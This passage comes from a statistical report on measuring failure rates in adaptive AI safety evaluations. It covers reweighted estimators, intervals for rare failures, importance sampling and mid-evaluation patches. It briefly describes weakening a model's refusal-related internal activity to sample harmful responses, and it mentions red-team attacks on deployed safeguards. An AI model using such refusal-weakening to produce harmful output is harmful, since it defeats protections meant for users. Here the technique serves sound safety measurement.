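An earlier version of the paper by Hadad and colleagues found the same pattern in a much shorter evaluation. The evaluation had five categories with averages from 1 to 5 and normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. It used 1,600 draws in batches, with sampling probabilities of at least 1%. Equal weights gave low bias and correct coverage for the highest category. Weights that declined on a fixed schedule made that estimate worse because they discarded good data from the end of the run. Uneven weights improved the estimate for the lowest category.

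### W-decorrelation

Reweighting is not the only way to obtain an approximately normal estimate. W-decorrelation, which Deshpande and colleagues proposed in 2017, starts from the plain average $\bar Y$ of a category and adds a correction that depends mostly on its earliest tests:

$$\hat p = \bar Y + \sum_t a_t\,(Y_t - \bar Y), \qquad a_t = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\left(\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right)^{n_t}.$$

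The sum is over the tests in that category, $n_t$ is the number of earlier tests in it, and $\lambda$ is a constant the analyst chooses. The formula does not use the sampling probabilities.

Hadad and colleagues compared W-decorrelation with the two-point rule. Both had correct coverage, but W-decorrelation had much higher variance and typically much higher mean squared error.

The coefficients $a_t$ shrink geometrically and add up to nearly 1 once the category has many tests. The plain average then almost cancels out, leaving a weighted average of the early tests. As more tests are added, its precision levels off at that of $2\lambda+1$ ordinary tests. With $\lambda = 20$, the estimate for a category with 10,000 tests would be about as precise as one from 41 ordinary tests. Increasing $\lambda$ uses more of the data but removes less of the dependence on early results.

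### Simulating the sampler instead of reweighting

Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, keep the plain average and work out its distribution by simulating the sampler. To test whether a category's true rate could be 10%, the analyst simulates the whole evaluation many times, setting that category's rate to 10% and the other categories' rates to their estimates from the data. If the observed average falls in the top 5% or bottom 5% of the simulated averages, the 90% interval excludes 10%. The interval contains all the rates that pass this test.

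Using the other categories' observed averages directly does not work when categories are nearly tied, because a small error in those averages changes which category the simulated sampler draws from more often. Cho and colleagues showed this with a sampler that divides its first 1,000 draws equally between two categories, then takes the remaining 4,000 from whichever looks better. The test wrongly rejected the true value up to 12 percentage points more often than it should have.

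Their remedy is to raise the other categories' averages slightly before simulating. The simulated sampler then tends to give the category of interest fewer tests, which spreads out the simulated averages and makes the interval more conservative. The amount added is $\log\log n/\sqrt n$ for a category with $n$ tests, so it shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows.

This method was more precise than reweighting in their experiments. They simulated three categories with pass-or-fail outcomes and success rates between 45% and 55%, and ran evaluations of 200 to 1,600 draws. They sampled with a version of UCB that had the same lower limit on the sampling probability as the simulations by Hadad and colleagues. The method's intervals had similar coverage to those from both weighting rules but were narrower on average, by up to 50% for the category with the lowest success rate. Its point estimate also had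 the smallest mean squared error in every setting.

Each result is an average over only 200 simulated evaluations. A measured coverage of 90% therefore has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so these experiments could miss a small shortfall in coverage.

Cho and colleagues also reanalysed a survey experiment in which 1,000 people said whether they would support different wordings of a ballot measure. The sampler had concentrated on the most popular wordings. For the three least popular, the simulated intervals were up to about half as wide as those originally published. For the most popular, they were wider than those from the best alternative, by at most 5.9 percentage points.

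The method does not divide by sampling probabilities, so it also works with deterministic rules such as UCB1, for which reweighting is impossible. The proof covers three kinds of sampler: UCB, a two-category rule that explores and then commits, and a randomized rule with a fixed amount of exploration and one clearly best category. It does not cover Thompson sampling with tied categories, the case that motivated the evaluation weights.

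In practice, the analyst must be able to rerun the sampler on invented results. This is easy when the sampler uses only counts of passes and failures. It is harder when a model writes each new test after reading earlier responses, as in CART, because the analyst would have to simulate both the test writer and the model under evaluation.

### Samplers that use features of the test

The same problems can be worse when the sampler considers features of each test, because it may test a technique often on one kind of request and almost never on another. Zhan and colleagues simulated the earlier example 1,000 times, with 1,000 observations in each simulation. The treatment of interest has an average outcome of 1 in the common context, which makes up 60% of cases, and 0 in the four rarer ones, so always using it would give a true average of 0.6. Each outcome also includes normal noise with a standard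 deviation of 1.

One estimate averages the treatment's observed outcomes in each context and weights those averages by how common the contexts are. It is far too low on average because the plain averages are biased downward. The AIPW estimate is unbiased but has high variance and heavy tails, even though the treatment is well tested in the context that supplies most of the cases. Nearly all of the variance and the heavy tails come from the rare contexts, which supply the other 40% of cases.

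Zhan and colleagues offer two versions of their weights. One divides each term by its approximate standard deviation, and the other by its approximate variance. The variance version reduces the error more, but their proof of normality covers only the standard-deviation version. An evaluator who wants a confidence interval as well as an estimate therefore has to give up some precision, much as with constant allocation in the simpler setting.

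Bibaut and colleagues warn that the earlier stabilized estimators, including the one by Hadad and colleagues, lose their coverage when the sampler uses features. In their tests on 57 datasets, only their own intervals came close to nominal coverage. So an evaluator who records the features but analyses the data with weights designed for plain categories cannot rely on the favorable results from the main simulations.

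### How far the results carry over to safety evaluations

To compare the gaps between categories in the main simulations with differences in failure rates, we can measure both in standard deviations of a single outcome. The highest and lowest categories were 0.35 standard deviations apart in the simulations with a small gap and 1.7 apart in those with a large gap. Failure rates of 10% and 20% differ by about 0.28 standard deviations, and rates of 1% and 2% by only 0.08. If one category failed 10% of the time, the other would have to fail about 75% of the time to match the large gap.

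Many safety evaluations should therefore resemble the simulations with a small gap or none, especially since few can run 100,000 tests. In those simulations, the plain average's normal interval failed badly and reweighting helped most. The large-gap case, where the plain average did well, is probably the least relevant of the three.

The normal approximation, however, is less accurate for rare failures than for the outcomes Hadad and colleagues studied. The noise in their outcomes was spread evenly around an average. Such noise is symmetric and has no extreme values, so the average of a few dozen outcomes is already very close to normal. They could reasonably conclude from the 50 observations in their lowest category that the approximation "does not require an impractical number of observations". Rare failures are highly skewed. Even without adaptive sampling, the usual 95% interval from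 a fixed set of 50 tests contains a true failure rate of 10% about 88% of the time. It contains a true rate of 1% only about 39% of the time, mainly because most runs find no failures.

The running example shows how much this can change the ranking of the methods. If we again fix the stage sizes at their expected values, we can calculate the coverage of the nominal 95% intervals directly from the binomial probabilities. We use the simpler version of the reweighted estimate for a single category, with constant allocation.

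| Estimate of A's failure rate | Coverage, A leading | Coverage, A trailing | Coverage, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain failure rate | 96% | 90% | 93% |
| IPW | 97% | 70% | 84% |
| Constant allocation | 97% | 84% | 91% |

Reweighting recovers much of the coverage lost with IPW, but the plain rate does better still, at 93%. Its coverage would also be 93% with 100 tests of A fixed in advance, so the shortfall from 95% comes from the small number of failures rather than from adaptive sampling. In large samples, reweighting does better than the plain rate because only the reweighted estimate's error is then exactly normal.

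The difference arises in the runs where A trails. The plain rate weights all 60 tests of A equally. Constant allocation gives each of the 10 late tests more than twice the weight of an early one. This reduces the estimate's precision to that of about 52 equally weighted tests and does more damage to the estimate if none of the 10 late tests fails.

The table shows that when a category has 60 tests and a 10% failure rate, a method with the right large-sample distribution can have worse coverage than a method without it. This does not mean the plain rate is better in general. Ignoring the adaptive sampling is riskier when the sampler is more aggressive, and the running example adapts only once and keeps every sampling probability at or above 0.1. In the main simulations, the lower limit falls to about 1 in 10,000.

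No published study appears to have applied reweighted AIPW to language-model evaluations, so there is no direct evidence about which effect dominates in practice. The experiments by Cho and colleagues come closest in the type of outcome, since they used passes and failures, and their budgets were ones an evaluator might really have. But their rates were around 50%, so the outcomes were almost symmetric, and even the category with the lowest rate had plenty of successes.

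Work on language models has mostly used other approaches. The study of model rankings from adaptively collected human votes estimated win rates, and wins are much more common than serious safety failures. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes its closest relative as a method that draws test items adaptively and puts confidence sequences around a weighted average. It also cites an analysis of how to choose which outcomes to label, a related problem in which uniform sampling may be competitive with active selection. If that also held for safety tests, some evaluators could sample uniformly and avoid the correction.

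Evaluators can test reweighting beforehand on simulated data that resemble the planned evaluation. Uchicago-pol-methods' R package *banditsCI* implements the two-point rule and the weights of Zhan and colleagues, and can simulate adaptive experiments with Thompson sampling. For a useful test, evaluators would replace the smooth outcomes of the published simulations with passes and failures at the rates they expect, keep the planned budget and lower limit on the sampling probability, and count how often each interval contains the true rate of the least-tested category.

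## Handling rare failures

In the running example, A fails 10% of its tests, and the normal interval for its reweighted estimate had somewhat low coverage. When failures are much rarer, the interval can collapse, whatever evaluation weights are used.

### When the interval shrinks to a point

Suppose A's true failure rate is 1% and the sampler gives it 60 tests. The model passes all of them with probability $0.99^{60}$, or about 55%. If it does, a running average of A's outcomes stays at zero, so the AIPW prediction is also zero. Every AIPW term is then zero, whatever its weight, so the estimated variance is zero and the 95% interval is the single point 0%.

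Better predictions make the problem harder to notice but don't fix it. Suppose the evaluator predicts the correct 1% for every test, and the model passes all 50 of A's tests in the first half and all 10 in the second. The AIPW terms now differ, but only because the sampler sometimes chose A and sometimes B. The estimate is 0%, with an interval from −0.3% to 0.3% under equal weights and from −0.2% to 0.2% under constant allocation. Both intervals exclude the true rate. Nearly all of the real variance comes from failures, so it can't be estimated from a run without any. Bootstrapping fails for the same reason, since every resample also contains only passes.

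The risk of a collapse depends on the expected number of failures, not the number of tests. Sixty tests at a 1% failure rate and 600 tests at 0.1% both produce 0.6 failures on average and have a 55% chance of producing none. If we treat the number of failures as Poisson, the plain rate's normal 95% interval contains the true rate about 45% of the time with 0.6 expected failures, 80% with 3, 93% with 6 and 95% with 20. A weighted estimate may need more expected failures to reach the same coverage, because some of the failures have to occur among the heavily weighted tests.

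Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found a milder version of this in simulated benchmarks. With 100 questions, normal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. This figure averages over true accuracies spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so few of the simulated models were close to perfect. For a model that almost never fails, coverage would fall much further below 95%.

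They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval contains every candidate failure rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from the candidate rate. After 60 passes and no failures, it runs from 0% to 6.0%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also uses Wilson as its default for pass-or-fail data. These intervals are for unweighted counts of passes and failures, so in a category with very few failures, the evaluator should report the unweighted count with a Wilson or Bayesian interval rather than a reweighted estimate with a normal interval.

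### Exact bounds after a clean run

A safety report usually needs an upper limit on the failure rate. The exact 95% upper limit after 60 passes is the failure rate at which such a clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%.$$

When a model passes all 60 tests, a common shortcut for the upper limit on its failure rate is to divide 3 by the number of tests, which gives 5%. The exact limit is safer here than a one-sided Wilson limit, which would be 4.3%. A model with a true failure rate of 4.5% passes 60 tests in a row about 6.3% of the time, so the Wilson limit would fall below the true rate more often than the nominal 5% of the time.

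The exact guarantee assumes the evaluator fixed the number of tests in advance. Suppose the evaluator wants to claim that a failure rate is below 5%. The exact limit supports this claim after 59 tests with no failures, 93 tests with one, or 124 tests with two. If the true rate is 5%, fixing any one of these test counts in advance leads to a false claim at most 5% of the time. But an evaluator who starts with 59 tests, and extends to 93 and then 124 whenever there are too many failures to make the claim, makes a false claim about 9% of the time.

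An adaptive sampler can unintentionally extend the testing of a category in the same way. This doesn't raise the error rate if the evaluator would make the claim only after a run with no failures, because the first 59 tests must then all pass anyway. Usually, though, the evaluator would also have accepted a longer run with one or two failures, and the error rate has to include these extra chances to make the claim. A confidence sequence accounts for them but gives a wider interval.

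The winner's curse also applies to test runs with no failures. If 20 categories each have a true failure rate of 4.9% and are each tested 60 times, on average one of them will have no failures.

### How much evidence a clean result provides

Kaur compares the hypothesis that the model fails at some elevated rate with the hypothesis that it fails half as often. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the elevated rate is 1%, then 520 tests without a failure multiply the odds in favor of that rate by about 0.07. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, the same result multiplies the odds by 0.77, so it is hardly any evidence.

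| Elevated failure rate | Chance of no failures in 520 tests | Tests needed to reduce the chance of a clean run below 5% | Clean tests needed to cut the odds of the elevated rate tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |

The last two columns correspond to about 3 and 4.6 expected failures at every rate. So a benchmark of a few hundred prompts can provide a good deal of information about common failures, but almost none about failures that occur once in 10,000 tests.

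Kaur also calculates that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 tests and an elevated rate of 1%, it is about 1.4 times as strong. Both results favor the lower rate in this case, because the elevated rate would produce 5.2 failures on average and the lower rate 2.6. At an elevated rate of 0.1%, a single failure favors the elevated rate, and this evidence is 1.7 times as strong as the evidence a clean result provides for the lower rate.

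All of these calculations treat the tests as independent. If 60 prompts come from six templates, ten from each, the outcomes within a template will probably be correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, a beta-binomial model raises the upper limit on the failure rate after a run with no failures from 4.9% to about 7%. In Kaur's view, an expert who chooses each of 100 prompts based on the last response has run only one trial, and a second trial would require starting again with a different expert or random seed. A sampler that adapts only its choice of category can still draw independent tests within each category.

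One campaign of this kind can still provide strong evidence. If it would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones, a single unsuccessful campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If it would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, and still 90% of unsafe ones, five unsuccessful campaigns provide less evidence than that. These success rates are invented, and measuring real ones would require reference models known to be unsafe or acceptable. Kaur found that laboratories almost never report these measurements.

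A clean result also bounds the failure rate only for the distribution of tests that produced it. If the model fails on requests that are almost absent from the test pool but common in deployment, no number of clean tests from that pool can bound the failure rate in deployment.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability as a one-sided test of whether its success rate is below a threshold. The paper also calculates the test's power, the chance of supporting the claim when it is true. Power can be low even when the model's true success rate is well below the threshold. With 60 trials and a 5% threshold, the evaluator can make the claim only if the model never succeeds, and a model with a true success rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of meeting that condition.

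Bukkapatnam and Karuturi conclude that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied. Their sequential test, which compares the evidence for two rates as results arrive, needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. Even with this reduction, a few hundred tests are too few to reliably detect a one-in-10,000 failure.

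### Sampling where failures are likely

The alternative to running more tests is to run tests that are more likely to fail, then correct for having chosen them. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of test $x$ under the distribution the evaluator wants to report on, and $Q(x)$ its probability under a different distribution, called the proposal. The importance-sampling estimate from $n$ draws is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,Y_i, \qquad x_i \sim Q.$$

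This is the IPW estimate with a stated target distribution in the numerator. It is unbiased if the proposal can produce every test that could fail under $P$.

Suppose 2% of the tests in a pool involve a certain software tool, and the model fails half of those tests and none of the others. The overall failure rate is 1%. Sixty draws from the pool give 0.6 failures on average, and the estimated rate has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. If half the draws come from the tests with the tool, each failure has a weight of 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, but the evaluator can expect 15 of them. The standard error falls to 0.22 points. Ordinary sampling would need 33 times as many tests for the same precision.

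The evaluator usually doesn't know where the failures are, so adaptive importance sampling uses early results to construct the proposal distribution. If the evaluator then fixes the proposal and estimates the rate from fresh draws, those draws are independent and their sampling probabilities don't depend on new results. This avoids the unpredictable variance that made evaluation weights necessary.

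In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to grade-school mathematics problems. They turned nine problems into templates whose names and numbers could vary, giving roughly 100,000 versions of each, and tested three fairly small models. A model failed a version if the majority vote over several attempts was wrong. The failures were highly concentrated. For one model and template, about 82% of them occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7.

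Kim and colleagues built the proposal with the cross-entropy method, which starts by drawing every value of each variable with equal probability. After each round, it keeps the versions that failed, weights them back to the original distribution, and shifts the proposal part of the way towards the values they contain. After ten rounds, they mixed the result with the original distribution, which is known as defensive mixing. If the original distribution makes up a share $\lambda$ of the mixture, no weight can exceed $1/\lambda$. They used shares of 10%, 30% and 50%, which limit the weights to 10, 3.3 and 2.

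The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template with 16 votes per answer. With four votes on the same template, the factor was 1.06. Many of the other factors were between one and five, and savings were small where failures were spread widely.

Kim and colleagues used normal 99% intervals and checked how often they contained a reference value in 100 repeats. They calculated savings only from settings with 98% to 100% coverage, but an evaluator who doesn't know the true rate cannot select settings this way.

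The method also has to find some failures before it can improve the proposal, because a round without failures leaves the proposal unchanged. Kim and colleagues excluded combinations of model and template from their main comparison if they had too few failures. Where they found no failures, they reported an exact binomial interval instead. Their rounds used at least 500 draws each, so ten rounds take at least 5,000 tests. The method therefore suits large pools of cheap, automatically generated tests better than an evaluation with 200 expensive ones.

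### Rare responses to a single prompt

A model can also give a harmful response to a prompt only once in thousands of attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token. When it generated 10,000 random responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

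To estimate each request's probability of a harmful response with less compute, one method samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. It creates this version by weakening the internal activity associated with refusal, then brings it closer to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities or by switching to the original partway through the response. Each harmful response is weighted in proportion to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified sampling process.

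Angell and colleagues' estimates matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for some probabilities around 1 in 10,000. More tampering with the model produces more harmful responses but also makes it less like the original, which raises the variance of the estimates. They therefore use the cross-entropy method to choose the tampering settings. Their approach requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm.

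The evidence is weakest for the rarest responses. The reference values came from 10,000 ordinary samples, so a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 is based on about one harmful response. The comparison also excluded any request for which ordinary sampling found no harmful responses.

Even an accurate estimate of the failure rate for one wording of a request may be a poor estimate for the whole category, because rewording the request without changing its meaning could shift the estimate by several orders of magnitude. The evaluator still has to sample many requests to estimate the category's failure rate.

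*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model rather than from a separate proposal. The method generates many responses in parallel and pauses at set points to group the partial responses by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It then copies some and drops others so that each group has about the same number. The weights of the resulting responses in each group add up to the group's original weight. The estimate is therefore unbiased however the responses are grouped, but its variance depends heavily on the grouping.

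Liu and colleagues tested this on toxic story continuations, which had a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000. The best version, which based its groups on the model's internal activity at first and on a toxicity score later, was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was 0.38 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, and random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient. Random grouping gave an estimate of exactly zero in 91% of runs. Even the best version's estimates had a standard deviation larger than the probability itself.

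In the same test, the average estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 35% too high, but that difference could easily be due to chance, given 40 runs and such a large spread. The spread also implies that their method was only about 0.6 times as efficient as ordinary sampling on this task, so the savings of 10 to 20 times do not carry over to every model and kind of failure.

Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when the definition of a failure changes after the samples are collected. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which made failures more than six times as common, and reused the old samples. Their best estimate was within about 1% of the new reference value. Angell and colleagues' method, with a proposal distribution tuned to the original threshold, gave an estimate 58% too low.

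### When the proposal misses some failures

A proposal can produce many failures and still miss an important kind. In the earlier pool, the model fails half of the tests that involve one tool. If a second, unnoticed tool has the same share of the pool and the same failure rate, the true overall rate is 2%. A proposal that draws 99.9% of tests from those involving the first tool and the rest from the remaining pool still gives an unbiased estimate. But 99.8% of 200-test runs include no failures involving the second tool. In those runs, the estimate is about 1.0%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.9% to 1.1%. In the few remaining runs, a single failure with a weight of 980 pushes the estimate far above 100%.

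Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, explain why the usual checks miss this. The variance of the estimate depends on how rarely the proposal produces failures and how unevenly it covers them. The evaluator can see how often failures occur, but the failures with the largest weights are the least likely to be sampled. The observed weights can therefore look stable and the effective sample size can look high, even when the estimate is far too low.

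Defensive mixing limits how large the weights can get. If half the draws came from the original pool, a failure involving the second tool would have a weight just under 2. But the evaluator would find such failures only half as often as with ordinary sampling, so the method doesn't reduce the number of draws needed to find failures that the proposal rarely samples.

Yang and colleagues also point out that earlier methods, including Angell and colleagues', need examples of the failure to construct or tune the proposal, and obtaining those examples may itself be a rare-event problem. They instead adjust the model's weights to increase a related quantity that is easier to observe. If the failure is an agent gaining elevated permissions and then deleting data, that quantity could be the probability that the agent issues a delete command. Choosing too broad a quantity mostly wastes samples, but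 an entire kind of failure can stay hidden if the quantity is too narrow.

In their most easily verified tests, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, even counting the training of the proposal. The events were appearances of particular words, for which the word's probability is an ideal signal. With 128 samples per estimate from the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error still averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. Estimates with this much error can separate a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, but they are not accurate enough to compare two similar models.

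### When the sampler has a different goal

Successful importance sampling gives failures small weights. An ideal proposal for a single prompt would draw only harmful responses, in their original proportions, and each would have a weight equal to the failure rate. The large weights would all belong to harmless responses, which contribute nothing to the estimate.

A sampler with another goal does not guarantee this. In the running example, when A trails, each of its later failures has a weight of 10 and adds 5 percentage points to the IPW estimate, whereas each failure in the example with one tool and 60 tests adds less than 0.1 points.

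Finding more failures does not guarantee a better estimate. In the earlier example of a common and a rare category, the search draws 80% of its 1,000 tests from the rare category and finds about 164 failures, while sampling in proportion to traffic finds 38. But nearly half of the deployment failures come from the common category, where the IPW estimate gives each failure found by the search a weight of 4.5. This large weight raises the standard error of the estimated deployment failure rate to 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.6 under proportional sampling.

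## When the model, the tests or the judge change midway

Every estimate so far has assumed that a category's failure rate stays the same throughout testing. Evaluations that run in stages often break this assumption, because people repair the model, improve the tests or revise the grading between stages. An estimate from all the tests is then an average of several failure rates, and reweighting changes how much each rate counts.

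### What changes between rounds

Developers often patch a system because of what testers have just found. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute probed prototype safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them in response, and the institute tested again. This work ran from May 2025 until at least the release of GPT-5 in August and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. A failure rate pooled over those months would not describe any one version of the system. Separately, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation built an attack on ChatGPT Agent that succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it exploited within one business day.

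The tests can also become harder while the model stays the same, as may happen when CART builds on earlier results. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports that people also revise their grading criteria as they see more of a model's outputs, an effect it calls criteria drift. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) warns that policies, graders and datasets change, so readers generally should not compare its scores directly with those in earlier system cards.

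### What each estimate measures after a patch

Let $p_t$ be category A's failure rate at the time of test $t$. Each IPW or AIPW term is still unbiased given the past, but now for $p_t$. The unweighted estimate therefore targets the average rate over the whole period, and the reweighted estimate targets an average under its own weights:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sum_t h_t\,p_t}{\sum_t h_t}.$$

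The weights $h_t$ depend on the sampling probabilities, which depend on earlier results. Two runs of the same evaluation can therefore target different rates.

Suppose a patch in the running example halves the failure rate of both families, from 10% to 5%, after the first 100 tests. Constant allocation weights each term by the square root of its sampling probability, so the first 100 tests get 43% of the weight if A leads and 69% if A trails.

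| Estimate of A's failure rate | Rate it targets, A leading | Rate it targets, A trailing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain failure rate | 6.8% | 9.2% |
| Unweighted IPW or AIPW | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Constant allocation | 7.1% | 8.5% |
| Plain rate from tests 101–200 only | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Only the last row is relevant to a developer who wants to release the patched model. The 7.5% in the second row is a clear historical average, but it would have been 8.75% if the patch had arrived after 150 tests instead of 100.

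The table leaves out the early luck that decided which family led. With only 200 tests, that luck is larger than the shift in the target. Under constant allocation, the estimate averages about 8.2% in leading runs, 6.8% in trailing runs and 7.5% overall. The overall figure matches the period average only because the upward shift in the target happens to cancel the estimator's small downward bias.

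More testing reduces random error but doesn't reduce the shift. With 20,000 tests in the same proportions, the target under constant allocation would differ from the period average by about 1.6 standard errors when A leads and 2.6 when it trails, so an interval for the period average would miss it far too often.

*Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) gives a similar example for the plain average. A treatment has no effect at first but later becomes harmful, so chance in the early results determines how often the algorithm uses it once it does harm. The average outcome therefore varies between repeats of the trial, however many people take part.

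### Treating the outcomes as fixed

Hadad and colleagues list changing distributions as an open question. Li and Zhao allow for such changes by using a design-based approach, in which the outcomes are fixed and only the sampler's choices are random.

To apply this to the running example, imagine that a test from A and a test from B are waiting at each of the 200 steps, and that the result of each is already settled. Write $Y_t(A)$ for the result of A's test at step $t$, whether or not the sampler chooses it. The quantity to estimate is

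$$\bar Y(A) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} Y_t(A),$$

the share of A's 200 waiting tests that the model would fail if it took them all. The tests can differ from one another in any way, and a scheduled patch simply makes the later results better. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) prefers this approach for online experiments because seasons, promotions and product releases make a single underlying population hard to justify.

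Li and Zhao prove that the unweighted IPW and AIPW estimates are exactly unbiased for this quantity. AIPW stays unbiased even when its prediction is poor, which is useful after a patch, when a prediction based on a running average still includes the old model's failures. In the running example, with a sampling probability of 0.1, predicting 10% when the true rate has fallen to 5% raises the variance of a late AIPW term by about 5%.

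A valid normal interval also requires that the total variance remain predictable and that the sampling probabilities not shrink too quickly. For bounded outcomes, it is enough that the lowest possible probability falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt{T}$, whereas the reweighted estimate allows it to fall almost as fast as $1/t$. Li and Zhao simulated 200 observations with steadily rising outcomes and a sampler that became greedier over time. The IPW interval had 94.5% coverage when the lower limit on the sampling probability ended at about 7%, 88.6% when it ended at 2.5%, and 75.4% when it ended at 0.8%.

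The running example has no such small probabilities, but its variance still depends on which family leads. With the patch, the design-based variance of the IPW estimate is about 0.3 times its average when A leads and 1.7 times its average when A trails. The unweighted estimate keeps its target despite this variation. Constant allocation keeps the variance steady, but the estimate then has no fixed target.

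Li and Zhao's variance estimate is also too large on average by design, because nobody can observe the outcomes of both waiting tests at a step. For a single rate, the excess is the variance of the outcomes across tests, divided by $T$. In the patched example, the true design-based standard error over all runs is about 2.9 points, and the estimated variance corresponds to a standard error of about 3.4 points. An evaluator would need almost exactly that extra margin to generalize from these 200 tests to others drawn from the same pools.

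### How large the shift can be

Li and Zhao also simulated what reweighting does when outcomes change over time. Over 200 steps, option 1's average outcome at step $t$ was $t$, and option 2's was $2t$. The sampler chose at random for the first 50 steps, then with probability 0.8 chose whichever option had the higher average so far.

| Quantity | True value | IPW bias | Reweighted bias |
|---|---|---|---|
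| Option 1 | 100.5 | +0.5 | −9.0 |
| Option 2 | 201 | −0.3 | +8.0 |
| Difference | 100.5 | −0.8 | +17.0 |

Option 2 was almost always ahead, so reweighting emphasized its later, higher outcomes and option 1's earlier, lower ones. This overestimates option 2 and underestimates option 1, making the estimated difference between them 17% too large.

Few evaluations will have a trend as extreme as this one, in which outcomes grow 200-fold, but the same mechanism operates whenever outcomes trend over time and sampling probabilities change. Both happen when a search concentrates on one category while its test generator improves, so reweighting would give that category's harder, later tests more influence.

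### When the change responds to the results

The design-based theory covers a patch only if developers would have made it whatever the sampled tests showed. Otherwise, later outcomes depend on which earlier tests the sampler drew.

Suppose the developer patches only the family that leads at the halfway point. A's average rate over the period is then 7.5% if it leads and 10% if it trails. The unweighted estimate still has an average error of zero relative to whichever rate applied, because each term is unbiased given the past. But the period average now varies between repeats, and Li and Zhao's theorems do not establish coverage for this case.

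A test generator that learns after every test causes the same problem. In the running example, it would learn from about 140 tests of A if A leads and about 60 if A trails, so the difficulty of the tests would also depend on early luck.

One solution is to change the model, the tests or the judge only between stages. Because all three then stay fixed within a stage, the evaluator can analyse each stage separately, regardless of what prompted the changes. The evaluator should also set the length of each stage in advance, since patching the model as soon as failures reach a threshold would bias the old version's estimated failure rate upwards.

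### Separate estimates for each version

If the evaluator knows when the change happened, the simplest remedy is to estimate the failure rate separately for the stages before and after it. If the sampler adapts within a stage, the evaluator can still use evaluation weights there, because the weights then shift emphasis only among tests of the same version.

The drawback is a smaller sample. In the running example, the patched model gets about 90 tests of A if A leads, which gives a standard error of 2.3 points. If A trails, it gets only about 10 tests. There is a 60% chance that all 10 pass, in which case the exact 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 26%. To make a useful claim about the patched model, the evaluator has to reserve new tests for every category in the report, including those that looked safe before the patch.

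Gradual drift is harder to handle because there is no clear point at which to start again. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, study intervals for the current difference between each option and a reference option. For $K$ options whose rates drift at a limited speed, the cost of keeping those intervals narrow grows in proportion to

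$$\frac{K}{w^2}\left(1 + \frac{L}{w}\right),$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $w$ is the width of the interval and $L$ is the most that a rate could move over the whole experiment. The first factor is the usual cost of an interval of width $w$. The second arises because the sampler has to renew its information each time the rates could have moved by about $w$. If the rates could drift by 10 points, an interval 5 points wide multiplies the usual cost by three.

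Sahu and Wells show that an evaluator cannot avoid this cost even if the same option is best throughout. The evaluator also has to assume a limit on the drift, because a sampler that concentrates on the best option may not collect enough data to check that assumption.

If a report needs a single failure rate across several versions, the evaluator should decide how much each version counts. Bofill Roig, Glimm and colleagues (2026), in *Estimands and estimation in trials with time trends*, discuss this choice for clinical trials in which treatments join and leave over time. The options include weighting each period by the number of people eligible for the comparison, weighting it by the number assigned to the comparison, and using only the latest period. Weighting by actual assignment is risky with an adaptive sampler, because the results then help determine the weights.

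### Differences within the same period

Comparisons between categories can be misleading even if a patch affects both equally. In the running example, the two families have the same failure rate at every moment. But when A leads, most of its tests come after the patch and most of B's come before it, so A's plain rate is 6.8% and B's is 9.2%, leaving aside the effect of early luck. Separate constant-allocation estimates only reduce this false difference from 2.4 points to 1.3.

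To avoid bias from time trends, Bofill Roig and colleagues recommend subtracting B's rate from A's within each period and then averaging the differences. In the running example, weighting the two periods equally removes the false difference and raises the standard error only from about 4.3 to 4.7 points.

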